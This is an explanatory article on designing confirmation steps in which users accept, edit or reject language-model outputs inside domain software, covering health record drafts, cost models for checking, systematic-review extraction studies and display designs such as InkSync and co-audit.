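# User confirmation of AI outputs inside working software: design, checking burden and failures

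## How a small model task and a user's confirmation fit into a program

Domain software is a program for one kind of work, such as a health record system, an accounting package or a code editor. Many of these programs now use a large language model, a system trained on a large amount of text to produce new text in response to a written instruction (the prompt), for small parts of the work. The model drafts a reply to a customer, picks the account code for an invoice or fills in one field of a form. Before the output takes effect, the program shows it to the user as a *proposal*, which the user accepts, edits or rejects in the *confirmation step*.

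The design spread quickly in health record software. In April 2023, Epic Systems, which makes such software for hospitals and clinics, announced a pilot in which a model drafted replies to patients' messages. Many US health systems have since rolled the feature out broadly, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, a statement from the American Society of Nephrology.

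### One proposal from trigger to log

UW Health, a health system in Wisconsin, was one of those that switched on Epic's link to the model GPT-4, and *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers in responding* describes what happens to a message there. The trigger is the message itself, which a patient writes in MyChart, Epic's patient portal. (In other programs the trigger is a click on a button, or a new record such as a scanned invoice.)

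The program then sorts the message into one of four classes that Epic fixed in advance: general questions, test results, medication, and paperwork such as forms for an employer. Each class has its own prompt, which the program fills with the patient's message, chart data such as age, allergies and current medicines, and the most recent clinical note. GPT-4 returns a draft, which the program displays along with the patient's message. The clinician can work from the draft or write a new reply. Nothing goes to the patient until the clinician sends the reply, which is the commit.

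The clinician sees only the draft that these steps produce. If the program classifies a drug question as general, the model works from the wrong prompt. If the relevant fact appears only in an older clinical note, the model never receives it. In both cases the draft may still read well, and a clinician who judges it by how it reads will approve it.

After the commit, a program should log what the model received, what it returned, what the user did and what finally went out, because without the original draft nobody can later tell an edited reply from an accepted one. It may also offer undo. A code editor can restore yesterday's version of a file, but a messaging program can't take back a message that a patient has already read. An error that the user misses does little harm if somebody notices it soon and can easily undo it, but when undo is impossible, the confirmation step is the last chance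 to stop the error.

### Text, records and actions

Clicking the same pair of buttons can commit a user to quite different things. The user may be approving text that will go out under their name, approving a change to a record that other people will rely on, or allowing the program to do something.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* prints some drafts of replies to patients beside the replies physicians sent. One draft, to a patient with a sore elbow and a knee that had got better, was 103 words long. It raised the possibility of an x-ray or physical therapy, explained where test results would appear and invited further questions. The physician sent 59 words. In another case the physician kept the first paragraph and added details about the patient to the second. These examples are too few to support a rate, but they show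 that a user confirming text decides both whether the facts are right and whether these are words they want to have written. The 103-word draft ended by stating that a named employee had reviewed and edited the message. That statement was in the draft before anyone had reviewed it, and would become true only if the physician did the reviewing and editing.

An "ambient scribe", which listens to a medical visit and writes it up, is one example of a model task that changes a record. In the version that *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes, the doctor gets the patient's consent and starts a recording on a phone, and the system uploads it automatically when the visit ends. A pre-filled progress note appears in the patient's chart in Epic 15 to 60 seconds later, sometimes with suggested orders. The model can also read the chart, so if the doctor says only "diuretic", it can match the word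 to the documented prescription, furosemide 20 mg once daily. This is useful, but the doctor then has to check the medication list too, because if the list is out of date, comparing the note with their memory of the conversation won't reveal the error. The system deletes the recording a week after it produces the note, and after that nobody can check the note against the recorded conversation.

A progress note is also text that a doctor signs, so the kinds overlap. A record such as this note differs because other clinicians and programs will later use it as fact. For example, the UW Health prompt includes the latest clinical note, so an error that a doctor lets through in a note can return as context for a draft reply. A code editor is a purer example because it proposes a change to an existing file, and the user can see exactly which lines the change would add and remove.

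The third kind is permission for an action. *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, gives an example from personnel software. The example is a demonstration for developers, not a product in use. An employee asks an assistant for time off. The assistant may look up the remaining balance and past requests without asking, because this doesn't alter any data. Booking, updating or cancelling leave changes a database, so the program first shows the request, such as three days off, with Confirm and Reject buttons.

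An action can be wrong even when every detail is right. AWS points out that the employee may only have wanted to find out whether the leave was possible. And if a date is wrong, an employee who can only answer yes or no has to reject the request and start over. AWS therefore offers a second method, "return of control", in which the program shows an editable form with the number of days and the start date, and the application itself carries out the request. But the assistant does not check the employee's edits. If it has checked a request for 3 days against a balance of 5, and the employee then changes the 3 to 100, the application has to refuse the request by its own rules, so it needs to validate the user's edits as well as the model's output.

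### Why designers expect it to work

The case for the design rests on three reasons, and each has an assumption underneath it.

Asking users to confirm small outputs assumes that checking takes less work than doing the task. An employee can read a form with two fields in a few seconds, and reading a hundred words takes less time than writing them. But the assumption may not hold for every small output. To know whether a short reply about a drug is right, a clinician may have to open the chart and read much more than the reply.

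The user knows the field and can see the evidence. A cardiologist knows what furosemide is for, and the employee knows which week the holiday falls in. This assumes that someone who could recognise an error will look for it and will have the evidence at hand at that moment. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, doubt this, based on research on military and industrial automation. They report that operators show automation bias, a tendency to accept a system's output uncritically that grows the longer the system has performed well.

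A person remains responsible for the output they confirm. Tsamados and colleagues distinguish two purposes of human control. One is to correct the system when it malfunctions, and the other is to provide a morally accountable party for decisions that need one, since the system cannot be that party. They find that existing approaches tend to pursue one purpose at the expense of the other. This can happen with a confirmation step, because every reply carries a person's name whether or not that person read it. Accountability can then look fully provided even when nobody is correcting errors. Relying on confirmation assumes that being accountable makes people check carefully, and that they have the time and authority to refuse.

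### From undersea robots to the code editor

The idea of a machine that acts only with a person's approval is much older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control underwater vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance. According to a later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed a ten-level scale to counter the common view at the time that a system was either automated or not. At level 1, the human does the whole job up to handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 4, the computer selects an action, which the human may or may not take. At level 5, it selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6, it tells the human in time to stop the action. At level 7, it acts and reports afterwards, and at level 10, it decides for itself whether to act and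 whether to tell anyone.

The Confirm button in the time-off example matches level 5 almost word for word. A draft reply fits less closely, because the clinician may rewrite half of it. Most later authors had reduced the original three-page table to a list. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to the table and found that it divided each level into functions, which do not include editing: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling.

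They also recovered the table's title, which limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step". This limit matters for domain software because one feature can combine steps at different levels. The UW Health program sorts the message and picks the context without approval, and asks the user to confirm only the draft. Calling the whole feature "level 5" would be wrong about most of its steps.

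Critics have complained that the scale gives designers no guidance, but according to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, its inventors never intended it to. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. Johnson and colleagues tried to supply some of the missing guidance by asking what the human and the computer must provide each other at each function. On their account, a human approving an action depends on the computer for the action itself, the reasoning behind it and some indication of confidence. Level 5 alone provides only the action.

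Newer schemes still draw on the scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps) by the role left to the user, from operator at level 1 to observer at level 5. At level 4 the user is an "approver", whom the agent consults only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs consent for something consequential. One open question at that level is how to prevent "meaningless approvals". *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces such scales back to 1978 and adopts the five user roles.

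In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a June 2025 keynote at AI Startup School, Andrej Karpathy, formerly director of AI at Tesla, described using software with a language model inside as a loop in which the model generates and the human verifies. He said both gain if the loop runs as fast as possible. His main example was Cursor, a code editor. A programmer could paste code in and out of a chat window, but Karpathy said a dedicated program works better. It keeps the ordinary interface, in which a person can do everything by hand. It also gathers the context, coordinates several models in the background and shows each proposed change as a diff, with additions in green and deletions in red. The user can accept or reject the change with a single keystroke. The interface is meant to speed up verification, since seeing a change takes much less effort than reading plain text.

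Karpathy advised speeding up the check and also keeping the model "on the leash". A change of 1,000 lines may arrive instantly, but he still has to make sure that it introduces no bugs or security holes, so he prefers to work in small pieces, one concrete thing at a time. A vague prompt also loses the time saved, because the result fails verification and the programmer has to ask again. Karpathy also wanted users to choose how much to delegate, using what he called an autonomy slider. In Cursor, it runs from completing what the programmer is typing, through changing a selected passage or a whole file, to letting the model change anything in the project.

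Karpathy's reason for keeping a person in the loop came from self-driving cars. In 2013 he rode in one around Palo Alto for half an hour without any intervention, and concluded that the technology was imminent. Twelve years later engineers were still working on it. Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, reproduces the slogan from his slides, which defines a demo as "works.any()" and a product as "works.all()", meaning that a demo has to work in only one case but a product has to work in all of them.

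Karpathy's argument is about speed, and he drew it from experience without offering measurements. It is hard to dispute that a small, visible change is easier to check than a large, hidden one. But a user who accepts every change without reading it will get through them fastest. Distinguishing that user from one who checks quickly and carefully requires measuring the model's errors separately from the user's.

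### Four measures

In an invented example, a program proposes account codes for 1,000 invoices in a month, and 80 of the codes are wrong. Users correct 60 of the 80 and accept 850 proposals without editing them. The same arithmetic applies to any confirmation step.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model error rate | Share of proposals that are wrong before anyone checks them | 80 ÷ 1,000 = 8% |
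| Catch rate | Share of wrong proposals that users correct or reject | 60 ÷ 80 = 75% |
| Residual error rate | Share of items still wrong after confirmation: model error rate × (1 − catch rate) | 8% × 0.25 = 2% |
| Acceptance rate | Share of proposals that users accept without editing, right or wrong | 850 ÷ 1,000 = 85% |

The residual error rate measures the errors that reach the customer, the patient or the auditor, and it depends on both the model and the user. Suppose the vendor installs a better model that gets only 40 codes wrong, but users, who now see fewer mistakes, check less carefully and catch only half of them. Twenty invoices still go through with the wrong code, as before. The formula counts only the model's errors that survive, so it misses any new ones that users introduce when they edit a correct proposal or do a rejected item by hand. An edit counts as a catch only if it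 removes the error.

The acceptance rate is the easiest of the four to collect, because the program logs every click, but also the easiest to misread. The 850 accepted codes in the example could include none or all of the 80 wrong ones, so with an acceptance rate of 85%, the residual error rate could be anywhere from 0 to 8%. Calculating the catch rate requires knowing which proposals were wrong, which the click log does not record.

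## Choosing tasks where checking costs less than doing

A confirmation step that lets few errors through can still waste time. Its value also depends on how long the check takes and how much harm a missed error does. We can express both in seconds of someone's time and compare the step with the alternatives.

| Way of working | Average cost per item |
|---|---|
| Doing the task by hand | d + qL |
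| Accepting every proposal unseen | pL |
| Confirming each proposal | k + pcf + p(1 − c)L |

Here d is the time the task takes by hand, and q is the person's error rate when working that way. The model's error rate is p, and c is the share of its errors that the user catches. The user spends time k checking each item and time f fixing each error they catch. L is the cost of an uncaught error, expressed as working time. If a wrong account code costs 20 euros to sort out later and a clerk's time costs 40 euros an hour, L is half an hour, or 1,800 seconds.

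Confirming beats accepting everything unseen when k + pcf + p(1 − c)L is smaller than pL, which simplifies to

k < pc(L − f).

The left side is the burden of a check. The right side is its average benefit, which is the chance that the proposal is wrong and the user notices, multiplied by the benefit of fixing the error now instead of dealing with its consequences later. Factories have long used a simpler version for incoming parts, in which inspecting every part is worthwhile if the share of defective parts is higher than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a defective one through. That version assumes the inspector catches every defect, which designers of a confirmation step can't assume of users.

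The formulas leave out cases where users reject a correct proposal, which takes time and can introduce new errors. L is an average, so it doesn't show the difference between a misspelt supplier name and a payment to the wrong supplier.

### Coding an invoice

Suppose a clerk codes invoices by hand, taking 60 seconds for each and getting 2% wrong. A model now proposes the codes and gets 5% wrong. The clerk needs 15 seconds to check a proposal and 60 seconds to fix a wrong one.

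If the clerk catches 80% of the wrong codes, an invoice takes 15 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 17.4 seconds on average and 1% of invoices stay wrong, which is both faster and more accurate than hand coding. If the clerk catches only 35%, an invoice takes about 16 seconds and 3.25% stay wrong, which is nearly four times as fast as hand coding but leaves more errors. Confirmation leaves as many errors as hand coding when the clerk catches 60% of the wrong codes.

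A manager with a stopwatch could hardly tell the careful clerk from the careless one. The careless clerk is even slightly quicker, because they stop to fix fewer invoices. (A later section, on why users approve wrong outputs, reports the catch rates that researchers have measured.)

Time and errors can be added up once L has a value. These are the average costs per invoice, in seconds:

| | L = 5 minutes | L = 30 minutes | L = 2 hours |
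|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 66 | 96 | 204 |
| Accepting unseen | 15 | 90 | 360 |
| Confirming, 80% caught | 20 | 35 | 89 |
| Confirming, 35% caught | 26 | 75 | 250 |

If an uncaught error takes less than about 7 minutes to fix, clerks should accept the AI's codes without checking them. Above that point, a careful clerk's check saves time, and it never takes longer overall than hand coding. A careless clerk, who catches 35% of errors, saves time over blind acceptance only if an uncaught error takes more than about 15 minutes to fix. Above about 59 minutes, checking carelessly and fixing the missed errors takes longer than hand coding, so the firm would do better to switch the feature off.

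### A better model makes each check worth less

If the vendor installs a model that is wrong on 1% of invoices instead of 5%, the check still takes 15 seconds, but there are only a fifth as many errors to find. At a 35% catch rate, checking now saves time only if an uncaught error would waste more than about 72 minutes. At an 80% catch rate, the threshold is about 32 minutes. The better model still reduces the total time spent on invoices, but a confirmation step that was sensible when the firm bought the software can become a waste of time after an update, even if nothing on the screen has changed.

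Users also choose how carefully to check. A clerk who looks longer catches more errors, but each extra second adds less than the one before. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes this choice in a cost model of the same form as the formulas above. A worker decides whether to hand a task to the AI and how much effort to put into checking the result, and redoes the task if they find an error. One formula the paper uses for the chance of finding an error is 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the effort and α is the worker's skill at checking.

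That curve can explain why a better model leaves as many wrong codes as before, as in the earlier invoice example. Take L as 30 minutes and set α so that 15 seconds of checking still catches 80% of errors. A clerk who minimizes total expected time then spends about 21 seconds per invoice when the model errs on 5%, and about 6 seconds when it errs on 1%. The catch rate falls from 89% to 46%, and the residual error rate is 0.54% in both cases. The residual rate stays the same because the clerk should stop checking when another second is likely to save less than a second, and that point depends on how many errors remain, not on how many there were at the start. The better model therefore saves checking time without making the books more accurate. With a different curve, the two residual rates would not match so neatly, and a real clerk has to guess the model's error rate. Still, a falling catch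 rate after an upgrade does not prove that people have become lazy.

Huang and colleagues are mainly concerned with a conflict of interest: the worker does the checking, while the institution bears most of the loss from errors. In their numerical illustration, the gap between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. For a cruder example using the invoice table, suppose an uncaught error means five minutes of embarrassment for the clerk and two lost hours for the firm. A clerk who could have caught 80% of errors but clicks Accept without looking saves about 5 seconds per invoice, and the firm loses about four and a half minutes. In the model, a worker can make this choice without any bias or miscalculation. Huang and colleagues also prove that the worker's best choice changes abruptly rather than gradually, so a small difference in checking skill can separate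 someone who verifies from someone who delegates without looking. These are theorems about a rational worker, and real offices will be messier, but they give an employer a reason to ask who bears L before blaming anyone's character.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies a similar argument to the whole economy. Automating a task keeps getting cheaper as computing costs fall, while slow feedback and scarce expertise make the result more expensive to verify. Firms therefore have a growing incentive to deploy unverified output.

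### Features of a suitable task

By the inequality, tasks are better choices when k is small and c is large, and short outputs help with both. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) calculates how much more checking a longer output needs when errors are sparse. In its example, an output has a 50% chance of containing two false claims and otherwise contains none. A reader checks some claims at random and passes the output if those are all true. For a passed output to have at least an 80% chance of being sound, the reader must check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. For a 90% chance, the reader must check 7 or 53 respectively. By the same arithmetic, if the reader checks only five claims in the 80-claim output, a pass raises the probability that it is sound from 50% to about 53%. The effect of length is weaker if longer outputs also contain proportionally more errors, because a spot check is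 then more likely to find one.

Even short output can be slow to check, though, if the evidence is somewhere else. Hospital coders translate a patient's record into standard diagnosis codes a few characters long. In *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, eight coders worked with and without suggestions from an earlier kind of neural network. With suggestions, their median score on a measure that counts both missed and wrong codes rose from 0.832 to 0.922, but their median time barely changed, from 5 minutes 39 seconds to 5 minutes 43. They probably still had to read the record to judge a code. The coder who did best alone became slower and slightly less accurate with the suggestions, while the one who did worst alone became faster and much more accurate, as one would expect if people with a low q have little to gain. In a newer trial, *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned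 LLM for ICD-10-CM coding*, ten certified coders spent significantly less time with a language model's help over 13 weeks, without losing accuracy.

A designer can lower k by putting the evidence next to the proposal, as an accounting program does when it shows the scanned invoice beside the proposed code. Otherwise k includes the time it takes to open another system, and many users will skip that step.

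Errors also need to be visible. Systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, provide good examples. Reviewers do data extraction, which means reading each paper and copying facts such as the number of patients into a table. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, tested TrialMind, a program that does a first extraction and lets the user click on a value to see the text it came from. Of 76 errors in extracting trial results, only 3 were values that the model had made up, and these were easy to spot because they had no source attached. A more common problem was a real number from the wrong place. For example, a paper might give the total number of patients who received a therapy and later report outcomes for those with one type of lung cancer. If the review is about lung cancer, the total is the wrong number,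 but a user who clicks on it will still find a real sentence that contains it.

Users can only notice that the total is wrong if they understand what they are being asked to check, so the user should be someone who could do the task alone. Research on accounting software, the closest real counterpart to the invoice example, is consistent with this. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT studied 79 small and midsize firms whose accounting software uses AI for tasks such as classifying transactions, and surveyed 277 accountants. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, accountants using such software closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner and kept ledgers that were 12% more detailed. More detailed ledgers aren't necessarily more correct, since a transaction can be filed under a specific but wrong heading. The software attaches a confidence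 score to its suggestions. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff*, reports that senior accountants step in when the confidence drops, whereas junior staff are more likely to accept even suggestions the software has flagged as uncertain.

Novices are the least likely to notice an error in an AI output, and they may not be able to fix one they find. This is a problem for anyone hoping to give the confirmation step to cheaper staff, even though novices take the longest to do the task by hand and so seem to have the most to gain.

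### Why omissions and free text do badly

Users can check a value that is present by comparing it with one passage, but to confirm that a value is absent they have to read the whole text. That reading is most of the work of doing the task by hand, so having the AI do the task first saves little effort when a value is missing.

Omissions are common. Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, had a customised chatbot extract data from 20 studies. Its most frequent error was to report a field as "not specified" when the paper contained the information. Human extraction took 36 minutes per study, while reviewing the chatbot's output took 13 minutes. Thirteen minutes is a good value of k only if the reviewer searched the paper for every field marked "not specified".

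A user who checks only the fields the model has filled in catches none of its omissions. In the TrialMind results, 37 of the 76 errors were fields that the program had left empty. In 10 of those cases, the document the program received didn't contain the information, so rereading it wouldn't have helped. A user who verified every filled field perfectly but ignored the empty ones would have caught 51% of the errors, which is below the invoice clerk's break-even catch rate.

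Omissions are harder to notice in free text than in a form, where a missing entry at least leaves a labelled gap. A summary of a patient's history that leaves out an allergy reads just as smoothly as one for a patient who has none. Free text also packs many claims into one proposal, so length is a problem, and its wording can differ from the user's own without being wrong. Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues found such differences in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, which compared a commercial research tool's extractions with a person's. The tool's answer was equal to the person's in 20.7% of cases and contained more in 29.3%. In the remaining half it matched only partly or deviated. The user has to judge which of those differences matter, which takes time on every item.

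Drafts of messages to patients have most of these drawbacks, and a later section covers the time clinicians spend on these drafts. A model can still write prose for a user to confirm, but the designer should expect k to be large and c to be low, and shouldn't take either figure from a task with fixed fields.

### The favourable case: extracting data for systematic reviews

The error rate p depends on the task as much as on the model. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four language models on six kinds of document work from regulated finance. All four made no errors when copying fixed fields out of fund documents, but their accuracy averaged about 80% when they had to work out whether an account balance agreed with a list of transactions. One model scored 93% overall but only 32% on the balance task, so a buyer who had seen only the overall score would have badly misjudged its accuracy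 on that task. The simpler documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, which makes the models look more accurate than they would be in practice.

Ahuja concludes that field extraction is worthwhile even if a person reviews every item, because checking takes much less effort than producing, but that judgement-heavy work is not. This fits the formulas, but Ahuja calculated how much of the output a reviewer would have to inspect and did not time any reviewers. The best evidence on timing comes from systematic reviews, where extraction is tedious and the source document is always at hand.

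The largest comparison is *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025), which covered 63 studies in six ongoing systematic reviews. In one process, a version of the model Claude extracted the data and a person verify it. In the other, people did all the work. Adjudicators who did not know which process had produced an entry then judged the differences. Across 9,341 data elements, accuracy was 91.0% with the model and 89.0% without it. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5% and 2.7%. Using the model saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

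The first process had a residual error rate of 9.0%, and the second had a q of 11.0%. This difference is small and nearly disappears for major errors, those with a high L. The case for the model therefore depends mostly on the 41 minutes, and Gartlehner and colleagues reported difficulty tracking time consistently. A preprint of the study, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, concluded that using a model can improve accuracy. The journal version describes it only as a potentially viable and more efficient alternative, which seems fairer.

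Missed items were the most frequent error in both processes. The process with the model correctly captured only 89.4% of the values it should have found, though 99.2% of the values it reported were right. People also miss items when they read a paper from scratch, so a model that misses some doesn't necessarily make the results worse. The versions of Claude in the study are now old. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, a protocol from June 2026, describes the same kind of comparison on 100 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but has no results yet.

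Smaller studies report larger gains. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of LEADS, a model trained specifically for reviewing medical literature. Two researchers each did 360 extraction tasks, half of them with the model's output to work from. Accuracy was 0.85 with the model and 0.80 without. The researchers timed themselves, and a task took 83.3 seconds with the model and 113.9 without. The same group's TrialMind study also had two participants, who each extracted data from five papers by hand and five with the program. With the program, accuracy was 23.5% higher than by hand and time was 63.4% lower. Because each study had only two participants, one quick or careful person could account for much of the result, even across the 720 tasks in the LEADS pilot.

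The LEADS times also show that checking can be worthwhile even when it isn't quick. Working from the model's output took nearly three quarters as long as starting from nothing, whereas the invented clerk needed less than a third of the time. In a separate test, annotators checked the model's output by hand and found that only 66% of study characteristics and 57% of trial results were right.

LEADS is not the only system with an error rate of that size. In a health economics case study, *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026) used a commercial platform to repeat a finished review of the costs of metastatic pancreatic cancer. Mean extraction accuracy was about 73%, and ranged from 58% to 88% between studies. On average, 13% of the values were incorrect, 8% were missing and 5% were incomplete. This is a single review on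 a single platform, sponsored by a drug company, so it is weak evidence about extraction in general. The 73% is also the model's accuracy before anyone corrected its output, so it isn't directly comparable with the 91% that Gartlehner and colleagues measured after verification. Starting from 27% errors, a reviewer would have to catch about 59% of them to get down to the 11% that the human-only process left in the Annals study.

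*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* reports a more favourable result, with a mean accuracy of 92% across screening papers, rating their quality and extracting data. The model took about 10 hours, compared with about 116 for people working in duplicate. The 10 hours don't include checking, but the paper's proposed workflow has a researcher verify everything, so the real time saving will be smaller.

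Accuracy also varies between fields. On immunotherapy papers, TrialMind was right on 95% of study designs but only 42% of results, and in the health economics study a quarter of the cost figures were incorrect. The LEADS pilot suggests that a model can still be useful for the fields it gets wrong more often. It saved the least time on study characteristics, which a reader can usually find in the abstract, and much more on trial results, where the model made more errors. The researchers said that even a flawed extraction helped them find the right place in the paper. For a field like that, the passage may be more useful to the user than the value the model extracted from it.

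## Showing the output so that its errors can be seen

The way a screen displays a model's output can affect whether a user notices an error. In an invented example, a property manager has to tell tenants about a boiler replacement. The program gives a model last year's notice and an email from the contractor, and the model drafts a new notice with four errors. It changes the office phone number without being asked. It gives Tuesday as the day the hot water will be off, although the email gives Thursday. It adds a rent reduction that neither document mentions. It leaves out the contractor's request that tenants clear the cupboard under the sink.

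### What each display exposes and misses

If the program marks what has changed since last year's notice, the manager will see the new phone number, which would be hard to spot in a clean copy. But the program also marks the new date and other necessary changes, so the marks don't distinguish errors from correct changes. It doesn't mark a line that should have changed but didn't. And a first reply to a new customer has no earlier version to compare it with.

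Some editors place each change in the document with its own Accept and Dismiss buttons. The manager can then read each change in context, and accept the new date but refuse the new phone number. An Accept All button removes most of this benefit. Judging edits one at a time also makes it easier to miss a conflict between them, for instance if one moves the work to the morning and another tells tenants to expect the engineer after lunch.

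If each claim linked to its source passage, a manager who clicked the link and read the email would see that the day was wrong. The rent reduction would have no link, or a link to a passage that doesn't mention rent. But as the TrialMind errors showed, a link can lead to a real sentence that contains the wrong number. No link would lead to the sentence about the cupboard, because links start from claims in the draft and the draft makes no claim about the cupboard.

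Highlights direct the manager to a few places in a long draft. Highlighting whatever appears in neither document will mark the rent reduction. Highlighting based on the model's uncertainty depends on how accurately that uncertainty is estimated, and a model that has misread Thursday as Tuesday may give the wrong day a high confidence score. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that reliable uncertainty estimates are still harder to compute for language models than for earlier predictive systems. With either method, the unmarked text can look as if somebody has already checked it.

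When a notice is split into separate fields instead of written as prose, the manager can check each field rather than judge the whole notice at once. An empty field labelled "what tenants must do" would prompt the manager to reread the email. Bracketed blanks in drafts of police reports, covered in a later section, work in a similar way. However, somebody has to choose the fields in advance, and a fact that fits none of them is left out without an empty field to show that it is missing.

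A program can also compare the source with the output and list what the output left out. This is the only display described here that would list the cupboard explicitly. But the list's accuracy depends on the quality of the comparison, and for a long source, most of the list may be things the draft was right to leave out.

The choice of display depends on which errors the model makes. TrialMind left fields empty far more often than it invented values, so listing the empty fields would have exposed many more of its errors than highlighting unsupported values.

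### InkSync: small edits with a warning

In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) combined several of these displays in InkSync, a text editor from Salesforce and UC Berkeley. They first surveyed 64 US office workers. When a chatbot returned a new version of a document, most respondents copied the parts they wanted into their own draft by hand, but 17% said they used the whole new version.

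InkSync has the model return a list of edits instead of a new version of the draft. Each edit contains the exact text to replace, the replacement and a flag for whether the edit adds new information. If the text to replace isn't in the draft, the program discards the edit. Otherwise it shows the edit inside the document, with deletions in red and insertions in green, for the user to accept or dismiss. InkSync also instructs the model to make many small edits, so that users don't have to approve a rewritten paragraph as a whole.

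The flag relies on the idea that a model may fail to detect that a claim is false but can usually detect that the author didn't write it. Laban and colleagues labelled 200 edits by hand, and their labels matched the model's flags 97.5% of the time. A flagged edit comes with a warning and a Verify button, which generates search queries and opens them in a browser. Later, an audit view highlights all the model's text still in the document so that the author or a colleague can check it again.

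The first user study tested the editing tools without the warnings. Each of its 52 participants used three of six versions of the editor to customise sales emails for a fictional travel agency, spending five minutes on each email. With an ordinary chatbot in a side panel, the average email still had 12.8 typos and informal phrases, about as many as with no model. When the chatbot's edits were placed in the document, the average was 11.6, a difference that could be due to chance. The full set of tools, which included automatic checks for typos and tone, reduced it to 5.2. People edited most slowly with the ordinary chatbot, probably because they had to transfer its suggestions to the email by hand.

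None of this helped with factual errors. A user can see exactly where an edit goes without knowing that its content is wrong, for example that a zoo it recommends closed in 2017. Of the emails written with some form of chat, 14.8% contained a major factual error, compared with 6% of those written without it. These figures are minimums because detection was partly automatic.

The second study tested the warnings with 35 people. The researchers instructed the model to insert subtle errors into about half of its replies, and they chose destinations that Americans were less likely to know (Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia). Each participant edited one email without the warnings and one with them, then audited an email that a participant had edited earlier.

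Participants kept out 23.4% of the wrong edits without the warnings and 43.5% with them, still less than half. The paper's introduction describes this as a 44% reduction in the wrong edits accepted, but that number fell from 2.3 to 1.7 per email, a reduction of about a quarter. When documents had both the warnings and a separate audit, people kept out or flagged 73% of the wrong edits.

The catch rate stayed low partly because people didn't check much. They started 2.1 verifications per email, about one for every three suggestions. A verification took 44 seconds on average, so the checks took about a minute and a half per email and kept out 0.6 more wrong edits, or roughly two and a half minutes for each additional error caught. That is reasonable for a false claim in a contract but a lot of time for a weak restaurant tip. If errors were rarer, catching each one would take longer. Participants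 also seem to have done the email without warnings first, so practice or growing suspicion may explain some of the improvement.

A newer prototype resembles InkSync's audit view but works while the user is writing. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, built an editor that shows writers how closely their text matches the model's suggestion. They tried it with four people, and it seemed to make them more aware of what they had taken from the model. But the display measures copying rather than error, so a true sentence copied word for word scores higher than a false one the writer has rephrased.

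### Co-audit: checking a calculation without reading the code

Marked changes and links only help users who can read what the model produced. Many people who ask a spreadsheet for a new column can't read the code that computes it. *Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "co-audit" for any tool-assisted check of a model's output. It describes two tools that Microsoft Research built for Excel. In both, the user asks for a calculation in English and a model writes Python code to perform it.

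One tool translates the model's code back into plain steps, a technique called grounded abstraction matching. If the user asks for average monthly sales, the tool may show two steps: create a column for the monthly average, and divide the sales column by 12. A user who knows that the column holds quarterly figures will see the mistake and can edit the step to get new code. Users also learn from the translation which wording the system handles reliably.

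The other tool, ColDeco, breaks the new column into helper columns that show intermediate results, each described in English. It also groups the rows by how the calculation behaves in them. In one example, the model has to build initials from first, middle and last names. ColDeco finds one group of rows where the code returns initials and another where it wrongly returns a missing value. A user can look at one row from each group instead of scrolling through the whole table. But a formula that makes the same mistake in every row may produce a single group, and then the user has to notice the error in the values.

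After an internal workshop in 2023, Gordon and colleagues drew up ten design principles. Four concern what to show: designers should cite reliable sources, use visuals as well as text, direct attention to the likeliest errors, and link parts of the output to the parts of the prompt or document they came from. Three concern help from outside the model: designers shouldn't rely on the model alone to check itself, should involve a second person, and should reuse tools made for checking human work, such as formula debuggers. The rest are to teach users how to write effective prompts, to let them choose between several outputs, and to make sure that the time they spend is worthwhile from week to week.

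These recommendations are preliminary. Gordon and colleagues illustrate them with examples but don't test them as a set. For the principle about likely errors, they cite an experiment with a search tool that coloured numbers by the model's confidence. The colours helped people find incorrect information faster.

### Highlights as deliberate friction

*Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a larger test of highlighting, which MIT and the consulting firm Accenture ran with Accenture's business researchers. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024), a commentary by Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, reports that there were 140 participants. Each had 70 hours to submit two summaries of company profiles. They could consult any source and use the ChatGPT text they were given as they liked.

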